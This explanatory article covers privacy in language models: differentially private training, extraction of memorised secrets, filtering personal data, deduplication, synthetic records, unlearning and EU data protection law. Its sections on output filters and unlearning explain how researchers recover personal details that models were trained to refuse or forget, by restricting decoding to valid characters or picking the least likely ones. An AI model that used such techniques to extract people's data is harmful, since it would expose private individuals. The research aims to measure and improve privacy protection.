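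At its release, VaultGemma was the largest open model pretrained entirely with differential privacy, according to Google's download page, *vaultgemma 1b*. Google seems not to have announced a larger one since. *JAX-Privacy* (2026), a paper on the software Google used, mentions private fine-tuning of models with several billion weights but names only VaultGemma as a privately pretrained model. *Private Tuning of LLMs in Practice* (Sinha, 2026), a June 2026 talk by one of its developers, used the same example. VaultGemma continues text but hasn't had the further training that would make it a chatbot, and it can read only 1,024 tokens at a time.

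### Private models make more false statements

Language models often make something up when they have failed to learn a fact. Ramesh, Pruthi and colleagues (2026), in *The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models*, tested whether private training makes this worse. They fine-tuned GPT-J, which has six billion weights, on about 20,000 Wikipedia articles written after its pretraining data ended. They then had it write the text of some of those articles from their titles. Software split the text into claims and checked each against the real article.

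They also tested VaultGemma and several ordinary models without fine-tuning them. The average share of correct claims was:

| Model | Articles on AI | Articles on science |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-J before fine-tuning | 32.9% | 52.1% |
| GPT-J, ordinary fine-tuning | 37.7% | 56.1% |
| GPT-J, private fine-tuning, ε = 16 | 33.8% | 53.6% |
| GPT-J, private fine-tuning, ε = 8 | 31.6% | 53.5% |
| GPT-2 1.5B | 27.7% | 39.1% |
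| VaultGemma 1B | 43.2% | 39.5% |
| Gemma 2 2B | 49.4% | 50.3% |
| Gemma 3 1B | 51.9% | 50.4% |

Ordinary fine-tuning raised GPT-J's accuracy on AI by 4.8 points. Private fine-tuning with an ε of 8 lowered it slightly, though that difference could be chance. The privately tuned model had apparently learned few new facts from the new articles. VaultGemma did no better on science than GPT-2, even though VaultGemma had probably trained on the articles in that test and GPT-2 was older than all of them.

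The checking software was a language model, and it often disagreed with people about whether an article supported a claim. Ramesh and colleagues had five computer science graduate students check a sample of the GPT-J articles on AI, who found a larger gap. Among the more accurate articles, the source supported 54% of the ordinary model's claims and 32% of those from the model fine-tuned with an ε of 16.

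These results partly show that a weaker model makes more mistakes. But the usual measure of a private model's quality, how well it predicts text, can fail to reveal these mistakes. Ramesh and colleagues found that privately fine-tuned models often predicted the text of the science articles better than the ordinary model did, yet got more facts wrong when writing their own text. A hospital that checked only the prediction scores might choose a model that writes fluent discharge summaries with more errors.

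The noise seems to flatten the model's predictions. Suppose an ordinary model gives the correct year of an event a probability of 0.8, while a private one gives it 0.4 and spreads the rest over other years. When asked for the year, the private model will be wrong more often. Ramesh and colleagues observed this flattening in their fine-tuned models, and it increased as ε got smaller.

They also measured how often a fact must recur before a private model learns it. They trained GPT-2 on invented facts, such as the capitals of made-up countries, repeating each fact up to 60 times in each of 15 passes through the data. Without noise, the model learned facts that appeared once per pass. With an ε of 30, it needed 60 repetitions per pass, and with an ε of 13 or less, it learned none of them. These thresholds would probably be very different with more data, since VaultGemma learned some trivia at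 an ε of 2 using batches of half a million sequences. But they are a serious concern for a small clinic with a few thousand records.

### How well does private fine-tuning hide repeated secrets?

Noor, Lyu and Jiang (2026), in *Frequency-Conditioned Privacy Auditing of Fine-Tuned Language Models*, fine-tuned four small models on 75,000 ordinary examples plus 800 secrets (email addresses and phone numbers), each repeated between one and 50 times. They then tried to extract each secret by prompting the models with the text that came before it.

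They trained each model in three ways: ordinary fine-tuning, fine-tuning with clipping but no noise, and DP-SGD with an ε of 5. Clipping alone comes with no mathematical guarantee, but it's cheap, so a developer might hope that it's enough. The models produced this share of the secrets:

| Model | Ordinary, 10 copies | Clipping only, 10 copies | Ordinary, 50 copies | Clipping only, 50 copies | DP-SGD, any number |
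|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 64.4% | 2.2% | 100% | 100% | 0% |
| Gemma 2 2B | 88.1% | 40.8% | 100% | 100% | 0% |
| Gemma 3 1B | 1.1% | 0.3% | 61.7% | 83.3% | 0% |
| VaultGemma 1B | 0% | 0% | 45.8% | 45.0% | 0% |

Clipping helped a lot for two of the models with ten copies, but it failed with 50 copies. With DP-SGD, Noor and colleagues extracted none of the secrets in 9,600 tests. They also extracted none when they sampled ten answers per secret or raised ε to 8.

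The tests recovered no secrets, which is better than the theory guarantees. For a secret with 50 copies, the group bound raises ε from 5 to 250, which guarantees nothing. Only 960 of the 9,600 tests involved 50 copies, and a more determined attacker might have recovered something. Still, the result suggests that noise protects secrets from ordinary extraction at much higher copy counts than the worst-case formula implies.

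Fine-tuning with DP-SGD made the models less accurate. On a test of whether one sentence follows from another, where guessing would score 33%, Gemma 2's accuracy fell from 86.5% with ordinary fine-tuning to 73.8% with DP-SGD. Llama's fell from 78.8% to 47.4%, and VaultGemma's from 54.1% to 32.4%, which is no better than guessing.

Some of this loss came from using the same training settings for all three methods. In a second set of runs, Noor and colleagues chose settings for each model based on how well it performed. Gemma 3's loss on the sentence test then fell from 16.6 points to 8.2, but Llama's hardly changed. *Differential Privacy in Machine Learning* (2025), a survey of the field, also lists sensitivity to settings as a drawback of DP-SGD and warns that the method can amplify existing biases. People with unusual records are particularly likely to get worse results, because the noise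 can hide a pattern that only a few records share.

VaultGemma's results also show that private pretraining doesn't protect records added later. Google pretrained the model with differential privacy, but after Noor and colleagues fine-tuned it without that protection, it leaked almost half the secrets that appeared 50 times in the fine-tuning data. In the second set of runs, it leaked 95.8% of those that appeared only ten times.

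### Private fine-tuning doesn't protect the pretraining data

The reverse is also true and affects many more people, because companies usually start from an ordinary pretrained model and apply differential privacy only when fine-tuning it. Tramèr, Kamath and Carlini (2022) point out in *Position* that this gives "absolutely no privacy" to the pretraining data. If Ines's page was in that data, a clinic could fine-tune the model on patient records with a very low ε, and the model could still produce her phone number.

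Developers have a strong practical reason to start with ordinary pretraining before training privately. Tramèr and colleagues compare results on ImageNet, a standard image-recognition test. A model trained privately from scratch got 39.2% right with an ε of 8, while one that began with ordinary pretraining on four billion web images got 86.8% with an ε of 1.

Tramèr and colleagues think such comparisons overstate how well the method works, because the supposedly private photos show the same kinds of things as the public ones. Medical records may look much less like anything on the web, so the pretraining would help less with them.

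Tramèr and colleagues object mainly to calling the result private. People post their contact details for a particular purpose, and sometimes others post them without asking. Someone whose details leak from a "private" model would learn that the developer had never considered their data worth protecting. The researchers suggest pretraining on carefully selected text, or on data from people who have consented, though it's unclear how good such models would be.

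Private fine-tuning is still worthwhile for the clinic's patients, whose records may exist nowhere else. In a talk, Sinha defined the aim as protecting a specific fine-tuning dataset from extraction. The clinic should describe the aim to patients this way, without implying that everything in the model is private.

### Where companies use it

The best-documented use is in phone keyboards. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2023) reported training and releasing more than twenty differentially private language models for Gboard, Google's Android keyboard. These models help predict the next word and correct typing errors. Google pretrained them on public data, so Tramèr and colleagues' objection applies here too.

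Google has since changed how it trains them. Phones used to compute gradients and send those to Google. *Toward provably private learning from federated data* (Daly, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) describes a replacement in which phones upload encrypted training data. Only programs that Google has published in advance can decrypt the data, and only inside protected hardware on its servers. Because the programs are public, outsiders can check how they add noise. Google has also used this kind of system to compile statistics on how people use AI.

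Each phone counts as one record here, which is a much better unit than a sequence of web text. The new system also spaces out each phone's contributions. For one English model, no phone took part in more than 3 of 5,000 rounds of training, compared with up to 8 in the old system. Because each phone contributed less often, the new system could meet the same privacy target with less noise, using a noise multiplier of 5.16 instead of 9.54.

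Google then compared the new English model with the existing one on groups of 3.5 million devices. With the new model, people typed about as fast and corrected the suggestions about as often, and the measured privacy loss was a third as large. Google does not report that loss as ε, but by a standard conversion with a δ of 10⁻¹⁰, ε would fall from about 8.3 to 4.7. Training took three weeks instead of two months.

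This is a success, with millions of users and no noticeable loss of quality. But the models had at most ten million weights, a hundredth of VaultGemma's size. Suggesting the next word also depends mostly on common patterns, which models can still learn well despite the noise, whereas people expect a chatbot to know about obscure composers and rare diseases.

### What the guarantee leaves out

Differential privacy limits what people can learn from a finished model about the records it was trained on. It doesn't stop the developer from reading those records, and DP-SGD by itself needs access to them. This is why Google's keyboard system also needs encryption and protected hardware.

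Differential privacy also doesn't cover what happens when someone uses the model. However small ε is, a company can log and disclose Ines's question about her tremor, and a chatbot's web search can turn up her phone number. Tramèr and colleagues add that the large models that benefit most from public pretraining usually run on someone else's servers. A company might therefore protect its training records with differential privacy while its users send new personal data to a third party.

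Differential privacy also doesn't prevent a model from using general knowledge to work out who Ines is from her posts on the piano forum. VaultGemma's poor scores suggest it would do this badly, but only because it's a weak model.

General knowledge can also hurt people directly. Suppose a privately trained model learns from thousands of medical records that a tremor in one hand, together with shrinking handwriting, often means Parkinson's disease. An insurer could apply that finding to Ines and raise her premium. The privacy guarantee would still hold, because the model would have learned the same thing without her records.

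## How far do data minimisation, filtering and deletion go?

Differential privacy limits what a model learns from each record, but it doesn't remove any records. Developers can also put less personal data into training, stop a finished model from revealing it, or try to delete it afterwards. These measures often require fewer resources than differential privacy, but they rarely come with a mathematical guarantee, so someone has to test how well they work.

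Data minimisation means collecting, using and keeping no more personal data than a stated purpose needs. This rules out a lot of data for a keyboard app that only suggests the next word, but much less for a chatbot that answers questions about anything, because almost any text could help with some question.

### Collecting less

The surest measure is not to collect the data. A developer could leave out leaked databases, people-search sites and personal social media pages. If no page with Ines Varga's phone number is in the training data, the model can't memorise the number, and no filter has to recognise it.

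Developers exclude sources one site at a time, though, and personal details spread between sites. The social security number that Hong and colleagues found in CommonPool was on two sites, so blocking one would have left the number on the other. Ines's page was an ordinary advertisement for piano lessons, and a rule broad enough to exclude it would also exclude many other small businesses' pages. So developers also have to search the text they keep for personal details.

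### Finding personal details in text

The cheapest way to filter personal data is pattern matching. A program might look for groups of three, three and four digits, with or without punctuation, and treat any match as a US phone number. But 2147483647, a number programmers often use, also fits that pattern and starts with a Dallas area code.

Subramani and colleagues wrote improved patterns for finding personal details, added rules to skip things like book numbers, and searched the Pile. Their main phone pattern matched 1,275,862 strings. Judging from a sample they checked by hand, only about 278,000 were real phone numbers, so deleting every match would have removed about a million other numbers. Email matches were more accurate, with about 12.6 million real addresses among 16.4 million matches. They didn't measure how many real details the patterns missed.

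Newer detectors are themselves language models that use the surrounding words. In April 2026, OpenAI released Privacy Filter, an open-weight model that can run on a laptop and labels eight kinds of detail, including names, phone numbers and passwords. OpenAI (2026) reports that it found 98% of the personal details in a standard set of synthetic texts, measured by token. It did much worse on short examples where the text gave no clue to what a detail was:

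| Detail | Found with a clue before it | Found with a clue after it | Found with no clue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Email address | 100% | 97.4% | 96.2% |
| Name | 99.4% | 95.5% | 88.5% |
| Phone number | 91.9% | 57.4% | 31.8% |
| Date | 89.4% | 49.6% | 22.0% |
| Address | 41.4% | 36.8% | 21.4% |

The words "call me on" just before Ines's number on her page would have helped a filter detect it. A filter would probably miss a bare number at the bottom of a page.

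The most sensitive details can be the hardest to find. Vats, Agrawal and colleagues (2026), in *REDACT*, tested five detectors on 1,000 AI-written texts in 25 languages. Microsoft's Presidio, a widely used tool that relies heavily on patterns, found only 7% of the details in the most sensitive group, which includes religion, health and criminal offences. Claude Sonnet 4.6 found 77%. It also had the best overall F1 score, 0.636, compared with 0.512 for Privacy Filter and 0.195 for Presidio. (The test is hard on Privacy Filter, which has eight categories where the test has 51.)

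A clinic could run a large language model over its own files, but a pretraining collection is far too large for that. Subramani and colleagues say that even Presidio is far too slow at that scale. Developers therefore tend to use the crudest filters on the largest collections.

Suppose a collection contains ten million phone numbers and a filter catches 99% of them, a higher share than Privacy Filter caught even when a clue preceded the number. The filter would still miss 100,000. If a model then leaked those at the 9.5% rate that Maricato measured, someone with the right prompts could extract about 9,500 of them. A filter that caught 91.9% would leave 810,000 numbers, and one that caught 31.8% would leave 6.8 million. The risk is higher for people whose numbers appear more than once. If a dozen pages have Ines's number and the filter has a separate 1% chance of missing each, the chance that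 at least one copy remains is about 11%.

A filter that removes most of the personal details from a training set may also lower the risk for the people whose details it misses. Borkar, Jagielski and colleagues (2025), in *Privacy Ripple Effects from Adding or Removing Personal Information*, fine-tuned GPT-2 on Wikipedia text with real Enron email addresses, each inserted once. They then gave the model 25,000 short prompts from unrelated web pages. A model trained on all the addresses produced 283 of them, while a model trained on half produced only 57. Adding other people's addresses made the original ones up to about 7.5 times easier to extract.

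Filters also remove things that aren't personal. *Utility-Preserving De-Identification for Math Tutoring* (2026) examined tutoring transcripts that a company had already redacted. It found 159 names that the redaction had missed, and 65% of the redacted messages had lost something that wasn't a personal detail. Numbers are a particular problem in maths lessons because a filter can easily remove part of the exercise.

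### Removing duplicates

Models memorise repeated text much more readily, so developers also remove duplicates. Software can find every long passage that appears more than once and keep a single copy. According to *Merlin* (2026), Katherine Lee and colleagues found in 2022 that removing duplicates reduced verbatim memorisation about tenfold. The survey *Beyond the Black Box* (2026) explains that it also tends to make models better at handling new text, so developers have a reason to do it even if they don't care about privacy.

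Removing duplicates may be especially useful for companies that train on conversations. *Predicting Memorization Before Fine-Tuning Language Models* (2026) found that the passages models memorised from chat logs and Enron emails tended to have many duplicates.

But most methods look for exact copies, and people rarely copy a page exactly. Shilov, Meeus and de Montjoye (2026), in *The mosaic memory of large language models*, trained four small models on invented passages of 100 tokens, together with altered copies of them. A copy with 10 of its tokens replaced added at least 60% as much to memorisation as an exact copy did. With half its tokens replaced, a copy still added 13% to 19% as much.

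Suppose eleven directories each copied Ines's page, changing a tenth of the words but not the number. Exact matching could leave all twelve versions in the data. By Shilov and colleagues' lowest estimate for such copies, the twelve together would have about the same effect as 7.6 exact copies (1 + 11 × 0.6).

Near-copies like these are common. Shilov and colleagues searched SlimPajama, a training collection whose makers had already removed duplicate documents. A passage that still had 1,000 exact copies also had, on average, about 3,000 near-copies that differed by no more than a tenth. Looser matching would catch more of these, but it would also delete pages that only share a template. Removing duplicates also still leaves one copy of each passage, and a model can reproduce text it has seen only once. Every address in Borkar and colleagues' experiment appeared only once, and the models still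 produced some of them.

### Replacing records with synthetic ones

A hospital that wants to train a model on patient records could have another model write fictional records that resemble the real ones, and train only on those. This protects privacy only if the fictional records don't reproduce real patients' details.

Ma and Rajtmajer (2026), in *Private Seeds, Public LLMs*, published a method for this in April 2026 and tested it on Reddit posts about poverty and on medical abstracts. It works in three steps:

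1. Software masks obvious identifiers in a private post and writes several summaries of it. It scores how closely each one matches the post, adds random noise to the scores, and picks the highest.
2. A language model writes new posts based on that summary.
3. Software discards any new post that is too close to a real one or looks memorised, then masks identifiers again.

Ma and Rajtmajer ran a detector on 1,000 synthetic Reddit posts from each of several models and found personal details in 0.5% to 1.2% of the posts. They caution that these need not be real leaks, because a model can invent a name or email address that belongs to nobody in the private data. The true leak rate could therefore be lower, but it could also be higher, because detectors miss some personal details.

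They ran this check with the noise switched off, so it did not test differential privacy. Even with the noise on, the formal guarantee covers only the choice between summaries, all of which come from the private post. Ma and Rajtmajer also tested posts one at a time. They warn that if a rare combination of facts turns up in many synthetic posts, someone could piece together a profile of a real person.

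Zhao, Schwarzschild and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring The Empirical Privacy Landscape of Synthetic Data*, compared several measures on the same records. They generated 5,000 fictional patients and added 100 more who each took a made-up drug, such as "Mabsartinib". Some of the added records appeared once and others up to 64 times. After fine-tuning a model on the records, they measured the probability it assigned to the made-up drug when given the start of a patient's record or asked about the patient by name.

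Masking identifiers with Privacy Filter protected drug names hardly better than no protection, because a drug name isn't an identifier. This result may overstate the harm, since a model trained without the patient's name can produce the drug name without linking it to anyone. A plain paraphrase usually kept the drug name. DP-SGD with an ε of 8 protected drug names well, but the model learned less about medicine.

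The best balance came from telling a language model to replace rare or distinctive details with plausible invented ones. When GPT-5.5 did the rewriting, the protection held up even for records that appeared 64 times, and the resulting model was only slightly worse at predicting new records. However, the method has no formal guarantee. GPT-5.5 protected patients better than Qwen3.5-4B, an open-weight model that a hospital could run on its own computers, but using GPT-5.5 would mean sending OpenAI the records the hospital was trying to protect.

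### Output filters and refusals

If a detail is already in the weights, the company can try to keep it from users with an output filter, which checks each answer before the user sees it. The filter might block phone numbers or any long match with the training text. *Reducing Logprob Without Causal Verification* (2026) describes a 2022 experiment by Ippolito and colleagues with a filter that blocked every exact copy. Slightly altered prompts still made the model produce memorised text in a different style. A filter that looks for 555-0142 could similarly miss "five five five, oh one four two". In OpenAI's tests, Privacy Filter found only 67% of the details with digits spelled out.

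Developers can also fine-tune a model to decline such requests. This changes the weights, but does it remove the information? Hu, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *On the Recoverability of Private Information Unlearning in Large Language Models*, invented 400 people and fine-tuned a seven-billion-weight DeepSeek model until it could answer every question about them. They then trained it to give answers like "I don't know" for some of the details. Finally they ignored those answers and looked only at the characters that could form a valid one, taking the most probable character each time. For a year of birth, for example, they considered only digits. The table shows the average error:

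| Detail | Error in the model's normal answer | Error using only valid characters |
|---|---|---|
| Blood type | 85% | 10% |
| Year of birth | 82% | 3% |
| Postcode | 47% | 13% |
| Social insurance number | 53% | 33% |

The scoring differs between rows. For the year of birth, an error of 20 years or more counts as 100%, so 3% means the recovered year was off by about seven months on average. The model had learned to refuse, but it still contained most of the information.

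### Unlearning

Machine unlearning is meant to make a model behave as if it had never seen certain data. The exact method is to delete the data and retrain from scratch, so that the new model never sees it, but *Auditing Language Model Unlearning via Information Decomposition* (2026) calls this infeasible for large language models. A developer could collect removal requests and apply them all when training the next model, but Ines's number would stay in the current one until then.

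Approximate methods adjust the existing weights instead. Ordinary training lowers the prediction penalty, and the simplest unlearning methods raise it for the unwanted text until the model stops producing that text. They often also train on some other text so that the model doesn't forget everything else.

Hu and colleagues tested several of these methods. After one of them, the model gave nonsense answers to questions about the postcodes that were meant to be removed. But by picking the least likely valid character at each step, the researchers recovered up to 97% of those postcodes.

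This works because the unlearning method makes the right answer unnaturally improbable. A model with no information about a digit might give each of the ten possibilities a probability of around 10%. If unlearning has pushed the correct digit down to 0.01% and left the others at about 11%, the correct digit stands out as by far the least likely. The trick did no better than chance on a model that Hu and colleagues trained without the forgotten details.

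The 97% comes from a small test of five people's postcodes, with four questions about each, which Hu and colleagues scored character by character. To recover the postcodes, they needed the model's full probabilities, the wording of the expected answer and the name of the unlearning method. An ordinary chatbot user has none of these, but anyone who downloads an open-weight model has the probabilities and could guess at the rest. One of the five unlearning methods resisted this attack much better, though a wider search still found traces of the postcodes. Settings that made recovery harder also tended to damage the model's other abilities.

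Even with exact unlearning, one person's removal request can expose somebody else's data. Borkar and colleagues removed every email address that their model had revealed, fine-tuned it again without them, and repeated the same prompts. The new model revealed different addresses, and it took four rounds of removal before no more appeared. The newly exposed addresses had already been close to memorised, and a further comparison showed that chance differences between training runs didn't explain the effect. Having fewer addresses in the data still lowers the overall risk.

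### Deleted files and downloaded copies

Deleting Ines's page from the training collection doesn't change the weights of a model already trained on the page. It does keep the page out of the next model and away from anyone who later steals the collection.

A company that runs a closed model can at least replace it on its own servers with a corrected version, which every user then gets. The developer of an open-weight model can also publish a corrected version, but can't recall the old one. Copies may be on thousands of machines, and other people may have fine-tuned them and published the results. A licence could require users to delete old versions, but the developer doesn't know who has them and can't check whether they've been deleted.

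Removing data from a model can make that data easier to identify, because someone with both the old and new versions can look for text that the old one predicts much better. Borkar and colleagues cite a 2021 study by Min Chen and others in which unlearning made membership inference easier.

### Chats

Until a company trains a model on conversations, they are only files, which are easier to delete than information in the model's weights. A short retention period limits how much data can be stolen or handed over at any one time. If someone has one conversation a day, a company that deletes conversations after 30 days holds about 30 of them, while one that keeps them for five years holds more than 1,800. But court orders and safety reviews can override the normal retention period.

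Users who remove personal details from a prompt before sending it don't have to rely on the company's promises about those details. *Redacting Personal Data* (2026) recommends this for businesses because a prompt can leave copies in several places, and someone then has to protect and eventually delete each copy. OpenAI points out that Privacy Filter can run on the user's own machine, so the original text doesn't have to leave it.

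How much the filter helps depends on whose data it is. Suppose Ines writes, "I'm Ines Varga, I teach piano at the conservatory, and my left hand shakes. Could it be Parkinson's?" The filter would probably mask her name. It has no category for health or employers, so it would leave in the conservatory and the tremor, and she needs to mention the tremor to get a useful answer. If she is logged in, the company may already have her name from her account.

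Redaction works better for her clinic. If the clinic wanted a chatbot to shorten a letter about her, its software could replace "Ines Varga" with "Patient 1" before sending the letter, then put her name back into the answer. The provider would learn that a patient has a tremor but not her name, although other details in the letter might still identify her.

### Do models need personal details?

Developers want as much useful text as they can get, which conflicts with keeping personal data to a minimum. OpenAI says it wants its models to "learn about the world, not about private individuals". Excluding identifiers like phone numbers should barely reduce what a model learns about the world. As Hu and colleagues note, one person's social insurance number doesn't help anyone work out another's, so a model that has memorised a million of them has learned almost nothing of general use.

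Using less text doesn't have to make a model worse either. *Beyond the Black Box* reports that models trained on heavily filtered and deduplicated web pages could outperform models trained on hand-picked collections. That filtering was mainly for quality, so the result is weaker evidence about the effect of removing personal details.

The case for keeping rare details is stronger when they are facts about the world as well as about a person. Borkar and colleagues note that some healthcare tasks may need personal information. If only three patients at a hospital had a certain reaction to a drug, their records could identify them but may also be the only ones from which a model could learn about the reaction.

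In a sample record from Zhao and colleagues' paper, the rewriting model replaced the made-up drug with imatinib, a leukaemia drug, although the patient's only listed problems were high blood pressure and tooth decay. A model trained on many such records could learn false connections between drugs and diseases. The paper's ability tests averaged results over ordinary records, so they could easily miss damage to the model's knowledge of rare conditions.

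It's also hard to judge the damage by reading the rewritten records. Zhao and colleagues had GPT-5.6 rate the quality of each rewritten collection, and the collections it rated higher tended to produce worse models (a correlation of −0.64). A developer has to train a model on the cleaned records and test it, especially on rare cases, to measure the damage.

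## What does data protection law require, and where does it stop at the model?

Developers can choose to filter or delete personal data, but in the European Union they also have legal duties to the people the data describes. These duties come mainly from the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since 2018. They clearly cover training datasets and chat logs, but regulators and lawyers disagree about whether they cover a model's weights. This matters to someone like Ines Varga, whose phone number may be in the weights.

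### What the GDPR requires

Most GDPR duties fall on the controller, the person or organisation that decides why and how to process personal data. Processing includes collecting, storing, altering and publishing data. A company outside the EU has the same duties if it offers its service to people in the EU. A person's phone number is personal data even if they published it themselves.

| Duty or right | Her old web page in a training set | Her question about the tremor |
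|---|---|---|
| Lawful basis | The developer needs one of six legal grounds, such as consent or "legitimate interests" | The provider needs a ground for answering her, and one for training on the chat |
| Purpose limitation | The developer must have a specific purpose and can't reuse the data for an incompatible one | A log kept to find faults can't automatically become training text |
| Data minimisation | The developer may use only what the purpose needs | The same limit applies to logs and memories |
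| Access | She can ask whether the developer has her data, and get a copy | She can get a copy of her chats |
| Objection | She can object to use based on legitimate interests, for reasons to do with her own situation | The same |
| Erasure | She can demand deletion on certain grounds, for example if the use was unlawful or her objection succeeds | The same |

Companies normally have a month to answer a request. A developer that scrapes personal data must also tell the people concerned, unless this is impossible or would take disproportionate effort. Few people receive such a notice, so most don't know whom to ask.

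The law gives health data extra protection by banning companies from using it unless an exception applies, such as explicit consent or the person having clearly chosen to make it public. If a pupil's mother wrote online about Ines's tremor, Ines didn't choose to make that public. In a 2023 case against Meta, the EU's Court of Justice held that the ban covers a whole set of data if a company collects it in bulk, can't separate the sensitive items, and has no exception for them. A large web scrape is almost certain to contain sensitive items.

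### The legitimate interests test

Developers can't ask everyone who appears in a copy of the web for consent, so in Europe they usually rely on legitimate interests. This ground allows an organisation to use personal data without permission if its reasons outweigh the effect on people. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the national regulators, explains how to apply it to AI in *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* (2024), which sets out three steps a company has to pass.

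First, the developer needs an interest that is lawful, clearly stated and real. Building a chatbot to help users can qualify, so most developers should pass this step easily.

Second, the processing must be necessary, which it isn't if a model trained without personal data would do the job just as well. Using Ines's phone number looks hard to justify, since a model learns almost nothing useful from it. The EDPB suggests replacing names and email addresses in language models' training data with fake ones. But a developer can answer that no filter finds every phone number among trillions of tokens. In practice, this requirement probably does more to make developers filter their data than to stop them from scraping it.

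Third, the company's interest must not be outweighed by those of the people affected. Regulators consider how sensitive the data is, how much harm could follow, and whether people could reasonably expect this use. The comparison comes out differently for scraped pages and for a company's own users:

- Ines had no relationship with the developer. When she advertised piano lessons in 2014, she could hardly have expected a chatbot company to train on the page, and she may not know that an archive kept a copy.
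- Someone who posts publicly on a social network does have a relationship with the company, which can notify them and offer an opt-out. The EDPB says that a sentence in the privacy policy isn't enough by itself to make the training something users should expect. Their posts can also describe friends who have no account and get no notice.

A company can improve its case with safeguards. The EDPB's examples include letting people opt out without giving a reason, waiting between collecting data and training on it, and leaving out websites that disallow scraping or carry particularly sensitive material. Measures that the GDPR already requires don't count as extra safeguards. The opinion leaves national authorities to decide, case by case, whether a particular company passes.

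### Are weights personal data?

In July 2024, Hamburg's data protection authority argued in *Large Language Models and Personal Data* that a language model's weights do not contain personal data. It gave the example of an invented woman called Mia Müller. A model handles her name as fragments such as "M", "ia", "Mü" and "ller", and its weights record how likely one fragment is to follow another. According to the authority, neither the fragments nor these relationships contain information about her. If so, storing a model would not count as processing personal data, and nobody could use the GDPR to demand access to the weights or erasure from them.

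The argument about fragments is weak. A text file stores Ines's name as codes for separate letters, and none of those codes identifies her either. The file still contains her name because a computer can reliably reassemble the letters. Cooper and colleagues found in tests that a model can do something similar with long passages of a novel, although it does so by computing probabilities.

The Hamburg DPA has a better argument about effort. Under EU case law, information counts as personal only if someone could identify the person by lawful means without disproportionate effort. The authority says that extraction takes expertise, that checking the results requires the original training data, and that getting around a company's safeguards may be a crime in Germany. This is a reasonable description of an attack on a commercial chatbot, but it fits an open-weight model much less well. Anyone can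 query a downloaded copy without getting around anything, and Maricato extracted phone numbers that way. A stranger who has one likely number for Ines can check it by calling, without the training data.

Five months later, the EDPB rejected a blanket answer. It held that models trained on personal data can't be assumed to be anonymous in every case. A model counts as anonymous only if two things are very unlikely for every person in the training data, given the means that someone might reasonably use:

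1. Someone extracts that person's data directly from the model.
2. The model reveals that data in answer to a query, whether or not the user wanted it.

The developer has to show this with documents and tests. Regulators can look at how the developer chose its sources, whether it filtered them, whether it used differential privacy, and which attacks it tested the model against. Passing a test is evidence only about the attacks it covered. If the evidence is inadequate, regulators can find that the developer has failed its duty to demonstrate compliance.

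The test is demanding because it must be met "for any data subject", so a model with a low average leak rate can still fail if a few people's details are easy to extract. Judging by Maricato's results, Pythia-6.9B would probably fail. VaultGemma has a much stronger case for passing, although its guarantee is weaker for people whose details appear in many documents. The test is also harder for open-weight models to pass. The EDPB says that an internal model available only to employees may need less testing than one available to an unknown number of people, and that filtering a model's answers may give no protection against someone with direct access to the model.

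*Language models with and without personal data*, by the Swiss law firm VISCHER, takes a position in between. It argues that whether a model holds personal data depends on which prompts people are reasonably likely to use in a given application, because the prompt is what makes it possible to identify someone. The same weights could then hold personal data when they power a people-search tool but not when they sort invoices. This approach makes sense for a company with one product, but it is less help to a developer that publishes its weights, because the developer can't know what people will ask.

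### The "not a database" argument

Stout (2026) raises a more general objection in *LLMs Are Not Databases*, a brief from the International Center for Law & Economics, a US think tank. Stout argues that memorisation is rare and that models hold no retrievable records, so the law should focus on what a system discloses. A false statement about someone may harm them, but it doesn't show that the model stored anything about them.

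That last point is right, and it is why tests of memorisation need a baseline. The evidence that memorisation is rare is less convincing. Stout puts the rate at about 0.1%, citing the 2021 experiment on GPT-2 in which researchers confirmed 604 memorised passages among more than 600,000 outputs. But the researchers checked only 1,800 of those outputs, chosen because they looked likely to be memorised, and about a third of them were. Since the rest went unchecked, 0.1% is a minimum.

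Stout also describes phone numbers as highly predictable text, but only the words around the digits are. He is more convincing when he says that people whose details appear on many pages are most at risk. Still, a low rate across a whole collection can affect many people.

Courts have faced a similar question in copyright law. In November 2025, a Munich court held that song lyrics memorised in OpenAI's models were copies of the lyrics. That month, the High Court in London held that the weights of an image generator were not an infringing copy of the photographs used to train it. These first-instance rulings dealt with different kinds of model, and neither concerned personal data. Still, they show that a judge might reject the argument that weights are only statistics, or the argument that they are copies.

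King and Saade argue that current ways of building large models are fundamentally incompatible with purpose limitation and data minimisation. They have a point, since a general-purpose chatbot has no narrow purpose to limit its data, but regulators haven't concluded that such training is illegal. So far, European regulators have mostly interpreted the old principles loosely to fit the models. The EDPB asks developers to describe the type of model, its expected functions and what they already know about its use, and it accepts that legitimate interests can be a valid legal ground.

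### If Ines asks for erasure

What Ines can demand depends on where her number is and on whether the model's weights contain personal data, which is disputed. In each case she needs one of the GDPR's grounds for erasure, and the company can invoke exceptions such as freedom of expression.

| Where her number is | If the weights hold no personal data | If the weights hold her data |
|---|---|---|
| The stored training set | The developer must delete it | The same |
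| The chatbot's answers | The company must deal with her request, for example by filtering its answers | The same |
| The current weights | She has no claim | She can ask for erasure there too, but the developer may be unable to remove the number without retraining |
| Weights other people have downloaded | She has no claim | The developer may have to tell others about her request, and other organisations may have duties of their own |

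A regulator that finds unlawful training can go further than an individual request. According to the EDPB, it can fine the developer, temporarily limit the processing, or order the deletion of part of the dataset. Where that isn't enough, it can order the deletion of the whole dataset or even the model. It has to judge whether the order is proportionate, considering the harm to people, the cost, and whether the developer could retrain instead. A regulator is unlikely to make a company destroy a model used by hundreds of millions of people over one piano teacher's number, but it might well do so if the developer had knowingly trained on stolen medical records.

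The likely result for Ines is an output filter. King and Saade point out that to stop a model from giving out certain information, the company has to keep that information. To get her number blocked, Ines may have to give it to a company that didn't otherwise know it belonged to her.

### Fines and court rulings

Italy's data protection authority issued the best-known fine, €15 million against OpenAI, in December 2024. It found that OpenAI had trained ChatGPT on personal data without first identifying an adequate legal basis and had not told people enough about it. It also cited an unreported data breach and weak age checks. OpenAI appealed, and a court in Rome reportedly annulled the fine in March 2026. That leaves Europe without a large, settled penalty for training a chatbot on scraped data.

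Regulators have had more effect on training with users' posts. In August 2024, Ireland's authority took X to court over its use of Europeans' public posts to train its chatbot, Grok. X agreed to stop using posts it had collected over about three months that year, and the authority dropped the case. In April 2025, it opened a formal investigation into the training.

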